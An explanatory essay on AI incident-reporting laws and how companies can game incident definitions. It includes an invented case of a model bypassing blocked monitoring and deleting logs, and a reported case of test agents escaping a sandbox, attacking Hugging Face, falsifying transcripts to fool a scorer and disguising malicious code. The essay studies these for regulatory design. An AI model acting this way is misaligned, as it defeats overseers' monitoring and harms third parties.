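# How incident definitions in AI reporting rules can be gamed, and how to write ones that are harder to game

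## What an AI incident reporting rule contains

AI incident reporting rules are laws and official orders that require companies to tell a public authority when an AI system has caused a certain kind of harm or, in some cases, has come close to causing it. Aviation and medicine have had similar reporting duties for decades, but in AI they are recent. US carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021, California's law for developers of the largest AI models took effect in January 2026, and the European Union, New York and Illinois have also passed rules. Every such rule contains an incident definition, which determines which events a company has to report. Its wording is important because the company itself is usually the first to judge whether an event meets the definition.

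In an invented case, an AI company lets one of its models work overnight on the company's own code while its engineers test new monitoring software. The software blocks a command. The model finds another way to run it, then deletes the log lines that would have revealed this. The next morning, one engineer describes the night as ordinary work in which the model hid a forbidden action from the company's monitoring, and adds that it could hide something far more dangerous in the same way. A colleague describes it as a trial of the monitoring software in which an agent overwrote part of a log, and notes that nobody was harmed and that the company's view of catastrophic risk has not changed.

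An honest person could sign either account. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, the account of a model hiding its actions during ordinary work describes a "critical safety incident", which the company has 15 days to report, but the account of an overwritten log probably describes nothing the company must report. The statute covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The remark about catastrophic risk helps the company much more than calling the night a trial, which helps only a little with the evaluation condition because a trial of monitoring software is hardly designed to make a model deceive anyone.

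### What the reports are for

Authorities collect these reports for early warning, learning and accountability. The California Legislature stressed early warning. Its findings describe timely reports as how government can monitor, assess and respond when threatening capabilities emerge in the most advanced models. The European Commission named early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust as aims in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the law firm Freshfields found much the same aims in the draft guidance itself.

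Learning from incident reports depends on someone compiling them. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's reports, must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three states exempt the individual reports from public-records requests, so the summaries, which will omit any event that falls outside the definition, will probably be most of what outsiders see.

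Road crash reporting is the clearest example of reporting for accountability. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), NHTSA, the US road safety agency, collects crash reports from carmakers to check whether they are meeting their duty to recall vehicles with safety defects. It intends to publish nearly everything it receives. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash.

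A single definition rarely serves all of these aims equally well. For early warning, an authority needs to hear quickly about events that have not yet harmed anyone, and must accept first reports that are only partly understood. Accountability requires establishing who caused what, which can take weeks. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, offers one compromise by allowing a company to send an incomplete initial report and complete it later.

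### The parts of a definition

Drafters put the parts in different orders and often fold several into one sentence. A complete definition still has to answer eight questions.

1. Who has to report? NHTSA attaches a list of named companies to its order. The state laws describe the developer instead, by the computing power behind its model.
2. Which AI systems does the rule cover?
3. What is the trigger, meaning the kind of event that starts the duty? It might be an injury, a crash or a loss of control.
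4. How bad must the event be? A severity threshold is the amount of harm or damage below which the company need not report.
5. What ties the harm to a particular system, and to the company that must report it? This test is the attribution rule. It can demand proof that the system caused the harm, or merely that the system was running.
6. When must the system have been active? Some rules set a time window around the harm.
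7. How long does the company have, and from what moment? The deadline and its starting point make up the reporting clock.
8. What does the rule leave out? Exceptions can sit in a section of their own, or inside the definition of some other term, where they are easier to miss.

The clock only sets a deadline. A company has to report an event only if the event meets all the other conditions and no exception applies, so the company can avoid reporting if just one condition fails.

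Suppose a car that is steering itself hits a parked van at low speed. Nobody needs hospital treatment, no air bag deploys, and a tow truck takes the car away. NHTSA requires a report within five days if the car has an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task in at least some conditions. The maker doesn't have to report the crash if the car has a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed but needs a human driver to supervise.

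A rule can require a developer to report incidents without setting a penalty for failing to do so. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every developer of a frontier model (one of the very largest AI models) must report critical safety incidents. But the clause on fines for a missed report mentions only "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

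### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Many regulators now start from the vocabulary in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

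A near miss is narrower than a hazard because it requires an event that could have caused the harm a rule is concerned with but did not. For example, an undiscovered flaw in hospital software that calculates drug doses is a hazard. If the software recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices, that is a near miss. If nobody notices and the patient is harmed, it is an incident. The OECD's definition of "hazard" covers both the flaw and the near miss.

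Laws do not reliably use these terms in the same way. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" is close to the OECD's "incident" because it requires actual harm. Three of the four categories of California's "critical safety incident" require death, injury or other harm. The fourth, which covers deceptive models, does not require harm, so it includes hazards and near misses.

An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes that the bill's supporters accepted to address opponents' concerns. One change limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Under the current law, stealing the weights of a frontier model (the trained numbers that make it work) counts as a critical safety incident under the theft category only if it results in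 death or bodily injury.

### The rules and their legal status

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, and New York's law both repeat California's four categories of incident nearly word for word. The categories are unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and the deception described above.

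"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

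The table sets these laws beside the European and federal rules. "As California" means that the wording matches in substance.

| Rule | Who reports | Which system | Trigger | Severity | Link to the system | Time window | Reporting clock | Main exceptions | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, fine-tuning included | Weights compromised; catastrophic risk materialises; loss of control; deception of the developer | Death or bodily injury for weights and loss of control; harm for catastrophic risk; no harm needed for deception | "Results in", "resulting from", "causing" | None | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Evaluations designed to elicit deception; risk from publicly accessible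 information; lawful federal activity | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As California | As California, if developed, deployed or operating in the state | As California | As California | As California | None | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours as California | As California, plus academic research at accredited colleges in the state | No: from 1 January 2027 |
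| Illinois, SB 315 | As California | As California | As California | As California | As California | None | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief; 24 hours as California | As California | No: from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems on the EU market | High-risk AI systems | Incident or malfunction that leads to a listed harm | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Harm follows "directly or indirectly"; a reasonably likely causal link is enough | None | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Medical devices, and some systems under equivalent reporting laws, report rights breaches only | Formally yes, since 2 August 2026, but see below |
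| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The largest general-purpose models | Serious incident | As Article 73 | As the definition of serious incident | None | "Without undue delay" | None specific to reporting | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |
| NHTSA, Standing General Order | Companies on the order's service list | Automated driving systems and Level 2 systems on US public roads | Crash | Death, hospital treatment, air bag, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user; for automated driving, also tow-away or property damage | System "engaged"; no proof of cause needed | From 30 seconds before the crash to its end | 5 days from notice; property damage by the 15th of the next month | Level 2 crashes with only a tow-away or property damage | Yes, until April 2028 |

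New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another firm, Wilson Sonsini. Its requirements for a published safety framework and independent audits begin a year later. So until January 2027, California's law is the only one of the three that requires developers to report anything.

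NHTSA issued its Third Amended order for road vehicles in April 2025. The order replaced the Second Amended order on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from the date of issue. NHTSA still treated it as current when it later asked to extend the data collection.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left Article 73 unchanged but postponed the part of the Act that determines which AI systems are high-risk. Under the amended EU AI Act's *Article 113*, that part starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such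 as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 73 therefore most likely has little or no effect before December 2027, though a lawyer could argue otherwise.

The European Commission's guidance does not resolve this. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September 2025. It took comments until 7 November, and its papers for the Omnibus proposal still listed the guidance as under preparation. In May 2026 the Commission's page offered only the draft, which should be treated as provisional unless a final version can be found.

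Article 55 already applies, and the providers it covers have been subject to fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission has published a reporting template for the models covered by Article 55. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### When a company stays silent

Companies fail to report for very different reasons, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to fix the rule.

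Creative compliance means arranging or describing one's affairs so that they satisfy the words of a rule but defeat its purpose. Suppose the company from the overnight case starts labelling every long internal run an "evaluation designed to elicit deception", without changing the work. The next time a model deletes its logs, the company cites the exception. A court might not accept the label, but the company has at least an argument from the text. Creative compliance is one form of gaming, which means changing conduct, labels or record-keeping to fall outside a definition.

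Evasion means breaking the rule. Suppose a company's safety team agrees in writing that its model's deception meets California's definition, but the managers don't report it. Better drafting would do little here, because the definition already covers the event and the company knows it. The authority lacks a way to find out about the unreported incident.

A company can also read a rule narrowly in good faith. For example, in autumn 2026 a maker of hiring software discovers that its product has been discriminating unlawfully against older applicants. Its lawyers conclude that no hiring system is yet "high-risk" in law, so the company fixes the product and makes no report under Article 73. The lawyers may be wrong, but the company did not rearrange anything to reach that conclusion, and the remedy is a clearer rule or final guidance from the Commission.

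These cases all look the same to the authority, because no report arrives in any of them. Telling them apart requires evidence from inside the company about when it adopted a label, who knew what, and whether its reasons came before or after the decision. A gap in the rule's wording shows only that a company could lawfully not report, and separate evidence is needed to show that any company has used the gap.

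## Why companies work to the letter of a rule, and how to predict where

Most of what scholars know about creative compliance comes from tax and accounting, where advisers have practised it for decades. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people, and on research into creative accounting with Christopher Whelan. Some people pay a tax bill willingly, some complain but pay, and some break the law by inventing expenses or taking undeclared cash abroad. People who can afford good advisers may instead use creative compliance, repackaging what they do so that they can claim the tax does not apply to it.

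### How a rule supplies the recipe

British employers once paid national insurance, a payroll charge, on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms began to pay large bonuses in shares, which employees could sell at once. The government then extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms switched to fine wine, which has a clear price and is easy to sell but does not trade on a recognised exchange. Their advisers could work out exactly what to look for from the wording of the amendment, and McBarnet calls such wording "recipes for avoidance".

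A more elaborate case from the research with Whelan involves a British law that required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its group accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled who sat on B's board. Advisers therefore split B's capital equally between ordinary shares, which A held, and preference shares, which A's bank held. Each holder appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A could win every vote, but B was not legally its subsidiary because A met neither test. A could therefore run risky or heavily indebted ventures through B, known as an "orphan subsidiary", and leave them out of the group accounts.

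Enforcement helped create this device. In 1981 the authorities successfully prosecuted directors for including in their group accounts a company that they said they effectively controlled but had not fully acquired. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Advisers could now argue that directors had to leave an orphan subsidiary out of the group accounts. A safety agency could make the same mistake by turning away reports of events that fall just outside its definition.

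Advisers look for gaps, exemptions, and precise definitions and thresholds, and an incident definition can contain all of them. California's definition does not cover thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, exempts deception evaluations, and sets a casualty threshold for catastrophic risk.

McBarnet and Whelan criticised this style of law, which they called formalism, in their 1991 article "The Elusive Spirit of the Law". Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*, quotes their description of it as "the use of clearly defined, highly administrable rules", which officials read literally. Formalism is attractive because everyone can see in advance where the line is, but this also helps people who want to stay just outside it.

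### Why it feels lawful

Companies that do this usually describe it as "perfectly legal", and they may be right. They have lawyers' opinions to support them, and often nobody challenges the arrangement. McBarnet argues that its legality is only a claim until a court decides. Even if the company loses, it has tried to apply the law rather than ignored it, which tends to protect it from the penalties and stigma of fraud. McBarnet has called creative compliance "fraud insurance" for this reason.

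Ambiguous law is part of the cause, but people must also be willing to treat the law as material to work on for their own or a client's benefit. People disagree sharply about whether that is acceptable. *Investigating Legal Consciousness through the Technical Work of Elite Lawyers* describes some people who regard tax avoidance as ordinary planning and others who group it with fraud.

Some companies that avoid a rule also think it is unfair. Picciotto gives the example of Sir William Vestey, whose family firm imported beef from Argentina and moved its headquarters there in 1915 to avoid British wartime tax on its worldwide business. Vestey told a royal commission that the firm did not want to escape tax, only to pay on the same terms as an American competitor that sold heavily in Britain and paid almost none. An AI developer might feel the same about having to report incidents that its foreign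 rivals don't have to disclose.

This makes enforcement harder, because an authority cannot punish a company that claims to have complied until it has refuted that claim. With tax or company accounts, the authority at least has a document to challenge. A developer that decides an incident is not reportable files no report, so the authority may never learn that there was a decision to challenge.

### Rules or standards

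One response is to write less precise law. A bright-line rule sets a precise test, often a number. A standard uses general terms, such as "material" or "reasonable", and someone uses judgment to apply it after the event. Many tax writers use "principle" to mean much the same thing.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content courts or agencies set afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. This favours rules for events that happen often and look alike, such as crashes in which an air bag deploys, and standards for rare events that nobody can describe in advance, such as a new way for a model to deceive its developer. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since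 either kind of law can be simple or complicated.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found that precise rules did not produce consistent decisions in nursing-home inspection. Australia, by contrast, got consistent ratings with just 31 broad standards, including one that a home should have a "homelike environment". In a planned sample of 50 homes, an independent inspector rated each home alongside the official team without comparing notes. The two sets of total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even for the "homelike environment" standard, the two ratings matched in 88% of homes.

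American inspectors had more than 500 federal rules by 1986, plus state rules. In three American studies that sent two teams to the same homes, the teams' findings overlapped by 8%, 25% and 58%. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because overlap in the faults cited is a stricter test than agreement on a total score. In the study with 8% overlap, the two teams' visits were also about a month apart on average.

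The explanation is more persuasive than the comparison, because the Braithwaites had watched about a hundred inspections in the two countries. No American inspector could keep so many rules in mind. Inspectors decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite, so more rules gave them more discretion. John Braithwaite generalized the argument in "Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty" (Australian Journal of Legal Philosophy, 2002). Precise rules give more certainty where the activity is simple and stable and the stakes are small. In complex, changing fields with a lot of money at stake, which include frontier AI, principles can give more certainty, because advisers build on each new rule and lawmakers respond with further rules.

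*On the Virtues of Simple Standards* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci) gives another reason to prefer standards. People differ in what they believe a standard requires, and their beliefs can correlate with what the law would ideally require of each of them. A developer whose model has just disabled a hospital's network is more likely to think a "serious" incident has happened than one whose model has garbled a spreadsheet, even if the law describes neither case.

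Standards have problems too. Julia Black of the London School of Economics notes the criticism that principles leave firms uncertain and let regulators act retrospectively. Companies also press for guidance, which can turn a standard back into rules. Britain's accounting regulator took nine years and four drafts to adopt a principle that companies must report the substance of their transactions. During that time, demands for guidance led to detailed examples, which some advisers treated as new rules.

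Broad wording does not stop creative compliance either. Parliament replaced the old definition of a subsidiary with one that depended partly on who actually exercised control. McBarnet describes how pairs of companies then set up joint ventures in which each owned half. Both companies claimed that neither was in control, so neither included the venture in its accounts.

The nursing-home result also depended on who applied the standards. Trained inspectors visited every home, and 93% of Australian directors of nursing had taken a course on what the standards meant. Under the AI laws, the developer applies the standard to its own incident. SB 53 already contains one such standard, "materially increased catastrophic risk", which gives the company's own safety staff a defensible reason not to report. Vague words make a definition harder to game only if someone outside the company can review how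 the company applied them.

Picciotto favours John Braithwaite's combination of a broad principle and a non-exhaustive set of detailed rules that serve as examples. An incident definition written this way would include a general duty to report serious incidents and a list of events that always count. The list would settle the easy cases, and the general duty would cover events nobody had thought to list.

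### What reporting costs, and what silence costs

A simple model shows when a company would rather stay silent. Let *R* be what it costs to report an incident, including staff time, legal fees, delayed products and lost customers. Let *H* be the cost of hiding the incident, *p* the chance that the authority finds out, and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about money breaks the rule when

*R* > *H* + *p* × *F*.

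Suppose reporting an incident would cost a large developer $3 million and hiding it would cost $200,000. These costs are invented, but California's SB 53 does allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. As in New York's law, only large developers can be fined for a missed report, so *F* is zero for a smaller developer.

The fine for violating NHTSA's Standing General Order can grow each day. When NHTSA issued the current version in 2025, the federal maximum was about $27,900 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report filed a year late could therefore cost a company about $10.2 million. The government adjusts these amounts for inflation, so a drafter should check the latest figures.

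| Invented case, with the real maximum fine | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 10% chance of detection | $3 million | $0.3 million | Hide |
| SB 53, certain detection | $3 million | $1.2 million | Hide |
| Standing General Order, a year late, 10% chance | $3 million | $1.2 million | Hide |
| Standing General Order, a year late, 30% chance | $3 million | $3.3 million | Report |

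On these numbers, a single SB 53 fine would not deter the developer even if the state were certain to find out. Hiding an incident could lead to further violations, because large developers are also liable for materially false statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to follow their own safety frameworks. Three maximum fines would deter the developer only if the chance of detection were above 93%.

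Now suppose the company can avoid the duty lawfully. For $150,000, its lawyers rewrite its internal categories so that the incident falls outside the definition. If *A* is the cost of doing this, the company avoids reporting when

*R* > *A*.

The fine doesn't add to the cost of avoidance, because the company has broken no rule. Suppose the legislature raises the maximum fine to $100 million. With a 10% chance of detection, hiding an incident now costs $10.2 million on average, so the company stops doing it. It still doesn't report incidents, because avoidance costs $150,000 and reporting costs $3 million. The higher fine has moved the company from evasion to creative compliance without giving the authority any more information.

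That is the extreme case, in which the avoidance is certainly lawful. Usually a court might reject the company's reading and impose the fine. If the chance of that is *w*, avoidance costs *A* + *p* × *w* × *F*. With a 10% chance of detection and a 20% chance of losing in court, the fine would have to exceed $142 million before reporting became cheaper. A drafter can also raise *w*. SB 53, for example, requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which should make a strained reading riskier. General anti-avoidance rules in tax law have a similar aim.

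### A test for drafts: label, event, knowledge

Fines do little against lawful avoidance, so a drafter has to make avoidance itself expensive. To do this, the drafter needs to ask three questions about each part of an incident definition and estimate a price for each answer.

1. Can the company change the label, so that the same event goes by a name the definition does not cover?
2. Can it change the event just enough to fall outside the definition, while the harm or danger stays the same?
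3. Can it avoid knowing the fact that would start the duty?

McBarnet's examples mostly concern labels and events. Knowledge matters more in reporting rules, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. California's 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" the incident. A developer that doesn't look for incidents may not discover any, although large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents.

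The table applies the test to an invented draft rule: "A developer must report any malfunction of a deployed model that its safety team finds to have caused an injury requiring hospital treatment."

| Words in the draft | Change the label | Change the event | Avoid knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "malfunction" | Call the behaviour expected; almost free | Little scope unless the company fixes the fault | Keep no record of what the model should do; cheap, but hurts engineering |
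| "deployed" | Call the release a research preview; almost free | Withdraw the model from customers; expensive | Little scope |
| "its safety team finds" | Have the team record "concerns" instead of findings; almost free | Give the investigation to another team; cheap | Never send the case to the safety team; almost free |
| "hospital treatment" | Little scope, because the hospital keeps the record | Pay for a doctor to treat the person at home; uncertain and costly | Do not ask what happened to the injured person; cheap |

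The draft has several loopholes that take almost no effort to use, and the company needs only one. The cost of avoidance, *A* in the model, is therefore the cost of using the easiest loophole. Tightening "hospital treatment" would be wasted effort while the safety team can decline to make a finding. The weak terms are easier to game than "hospital treatment" because they depend on the company's own labels and procedures rather than on a decision by someone outside it.

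Relabelling is also cheaper than it first appears, because the company pays its lawyers once for a label it can use for every later incident. Changing the events themselves usually costs money each time. A drafter should therefore worry more about a label that covers a whole class of incidents than about an awkward trick that might work for one.

Avoiding a report is a problem only if the danger continues, so the test needs some care when a company changes the events themselves. If a company makes its model safer to avoid having to report injuries, the rule has worked, just as it has when a carmaker prevents crashes.

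### What the model leaves out

The strict model assumes that companies care only about the costs in the formula. In *Legal Innovation and the Compliance Paradox*, Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2008) point out that economists have traditionally treated legal penalties as prices, and study how forces outside the law also affect behaviour. For AI developers, these forces include customers' trust, employees' opinions and the fear of stricter regulation.

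Lost business can cost a company more than the fine. In the invented SB 53 case with a 10% chance of detection, the developer would report if it expected exposure to lose it more than $27 million in business. A loss of that size is plausible for a company with revenues above $500 million. The risk also matters when avoiding a report is lawful, because a customer who learns of a concealed incident may not care that the company had a good legal argument.

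Companies can also be reluctant to report because they want to protect their reputation, since a report may drive customers away. This effect should be stronger for NHTSA's crash reports, which are mostly public, than for California's reports, which are largely confidential.

Some companies disclose more than the law requires. The California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, but that reporting across the industry was not consistent or sufficient. This is good evidence that companies will publish policies without being forced to, but weaker evidence that they will report incidents, which are more embarrassing. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that an authority people regard as legitimate can usually win compliance without using its strongest penalties, though people know it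 has them.

Honest companies may also read a rule differently from the regulator. Picciotto thinks this is normal, and that people who believe they comply can look like avoiders to an official. When Picciotto asked about half a dozen staff at a tax research centre what a basic rule on deductions meant, their answers differed significantly. Picciotto calls the survey unscientific, but the respondents worked on tax compliance. A drafter can use the model to find where a company would have a reason to game a definition, but not to identify a company that has done so.

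### What would prove gaming

To show that a company has gamed an incident definition, an investigator needs to establish that the company changed its conduct, labels or record-keeping, that the change moved events outside the definition, and that the company made the change for that purpose. A lack of reports doesn't prove any of these, and even a fall in reports after a new rule could mean that systems have become safer.

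Suppose a developer labels 5% of its long internal runs "evaluations designed to elicit deception" in 2025, and 60% in 2026, after SB 53 takes effect. The timing is suspicious, but the company may have started testing more. The evidence that it relabeled runs to avoid reporting is stronger if engineers planned and ran the work exactly as before, or if the company added the label only after a model misbehaved. It is stronger still if a lawyer's memo recommended the label because it would avoid reports, or if the company described the same runs to customers as ordinary product development.

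Companies can also tailor their records to a rule. After British courts struck down a tax scheme that had no business purpose, promoters built business purposes into later schemes and recorded them with what one of McBarnet's interviewees called "careful minuting". An investigator should give more weight to records staff made for engineering purposes before anyone thought about the reporting rule than to a justification lawyers prepared afterwards.

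Statistics can sometimes show that companies in an industry are gaming a rule without showing which ones. The best-known sign is bunching, where unnaturally many cases fall just on the favourable side of a threshold. Accusing a specific company usually also requires documents or testimony.

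## Choosing the event that triggers a report

A drafter first has to decide what kind of event should trigger a report. The rule can require a report only after harm, such as an injury or a wrecked computer network. It can cover dangerous events whether or not they hurt anyone, such as a model acting outside its developer's control. Or it can cover failed safeguards, such as a model evading a monitor, even if the model then does nothing dangerous.

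### Harm, danger or a failed safeguard

A harm trigger produces few reports and few disputes, because an injury usually leaves records outside the company. But the authority then learns of a danger only if someone happens to get hurt. If a model escapes its developer's control ten times and hurts someone only on the tenth, the authority receives one report, after the injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that the government and the public will already know about events that cause massive damage or loss of life. The authority would therefore learn little from a rule that covers only those events.

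A trigger based on dangerous events gives earlier warning than one based on harm, but it produces more reports and requires vaguer wording. It is easier to agree on whether someone went to hospital than on whether a developer lost control of its model.

Requiring companies to report failed safeguards gives the earliest warnings, but it also rewards them for having fewer safeguards. A developer that never isolates its test models has no isolation failures to report. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment turns up, and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. A drafter who makes safeguard failures the trigger therefore also needs to list the safeguards that every developer must have.

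| Trigger | Warnings the authority misses | Number of reports | Cheapest way to avoid reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Every dangerous event that ends harmlessly | Low | Don't ask the people affected what happened |
| Dangerous event | Failures that staff catch before the model does anything dangerous | Higher | Dispute the label, for example by calling a loss of control "unexpected behaviour" |
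| Failed safeguard | Dangers that no safeguard was there to stop | Highest | Install fewer safeguards, or describe fewer in writing |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The other was a more capable research model that the company says it did not intend for production. According to *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report that month by the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the open internet.

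OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only inside a test. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down without outside help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

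METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three worked within limits on dates and questions agreed with the company. They found that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

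In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes two earlier problems: agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and agents compromising an internal service and causing an outage in early July. Nobody was hurt either time, so a harm trigger would have produced no report, though a trigger for failed safeguards might have. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, a report on that activity would have reached the state by mid-June, about three weeks before the attack. The report might not have prevented anything, but officials could at least have asked what the company was doing about the activity.

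### California's harm categories

California's law was already in force in July. The break-in falls outside all three of the categories that require harm, for slightly different reasons.

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Whether they reached any model weights doesn't matter for reporting purposes, because the category for compromised weights requires death or bodily injury and the attack injured nobody.

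The incident fits the definition of harm from a catastrophic risk more closely than it first appears. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition lists both. But they did not cause the mass casualties or enormous property damage that it also requires.

The remaining harm category covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for several days, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Without the words about death and injury, this category would probably have required the company to report the break-in. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is hard to define.

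### The deception category, element by element

The fourth category, deception of the developer, does not require harm. In July, when little about the incident was public, Arnold and Llerena checked it against each of the category's three elements and concluded that it was arguably not reportable. METR's findings, published on 26 August, change part of that analysis.

**Deception of the developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. Public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR found that they had. At least a fifth of the agents it studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries.

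A lawyer for the company could still argue that the agents were cheating in an exam rather than deceiving the people who run it. METR reports that whenever the agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, "not humans". The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious trials.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the scorer belongs to the developer, and the developer's staff rely on the same transcripts to find out what their agents have done. A false entry interferes with monitoring whether the agent wrote it for the scorer or for a person, and the statute's text does not require the model to intend to deceive a human. After August, this element is probably satisfied, though no court has considered it.

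METR also describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. This is easier to recognise as deception than anything in the transcripts, but it doesn't count towards the California category because the target was Hugging Face and the category only covers deception of the model's developer.

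**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's closer reading is better. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which means the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and nothing suggests that it wanted to see whether the agents would falsify records or attack a real company. Mission Local also left out this qualification when it summarised the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". If two news organisations can miss the qualification in good faith, a company that has a reason to ignore it can do so too.

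Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of mass death or damage. Any improvement in a model's abilities slightly increases the possible consequences of its actions, so an ability to hack without help cannot satisfy this element alone.

However, hundreds of agents worked together for days on an attack nobody had asked for, and METR thinks they reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Someone who had assumed that a sandbox would hold, or that agents would not organise themselves, should now think a catastrophe more likely.

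But the statute gives no baseline for "increased". A developer that had already rated its model as dangerously good at hacking could argue that the incident merely confirmed its assessment, while one that had rated the same model as safe would have more trouble arguing this. The wording therefore gives the more worried company a better excuse for not reporting, which can't be what the legislature wanted. A drafter who keeps this kind of test should at least specify the baseline, for example the risk described in the developer's last published assessment.

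Requiring all three elements together also weakens the rule more than any one of them does alone. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each element is 60% likely to be satisfied and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are satisfied is about 22%, so the lawyer can honestly advise that no report is due. Each condition added to a definition, however reasonable it sounds, makes a report less likely.

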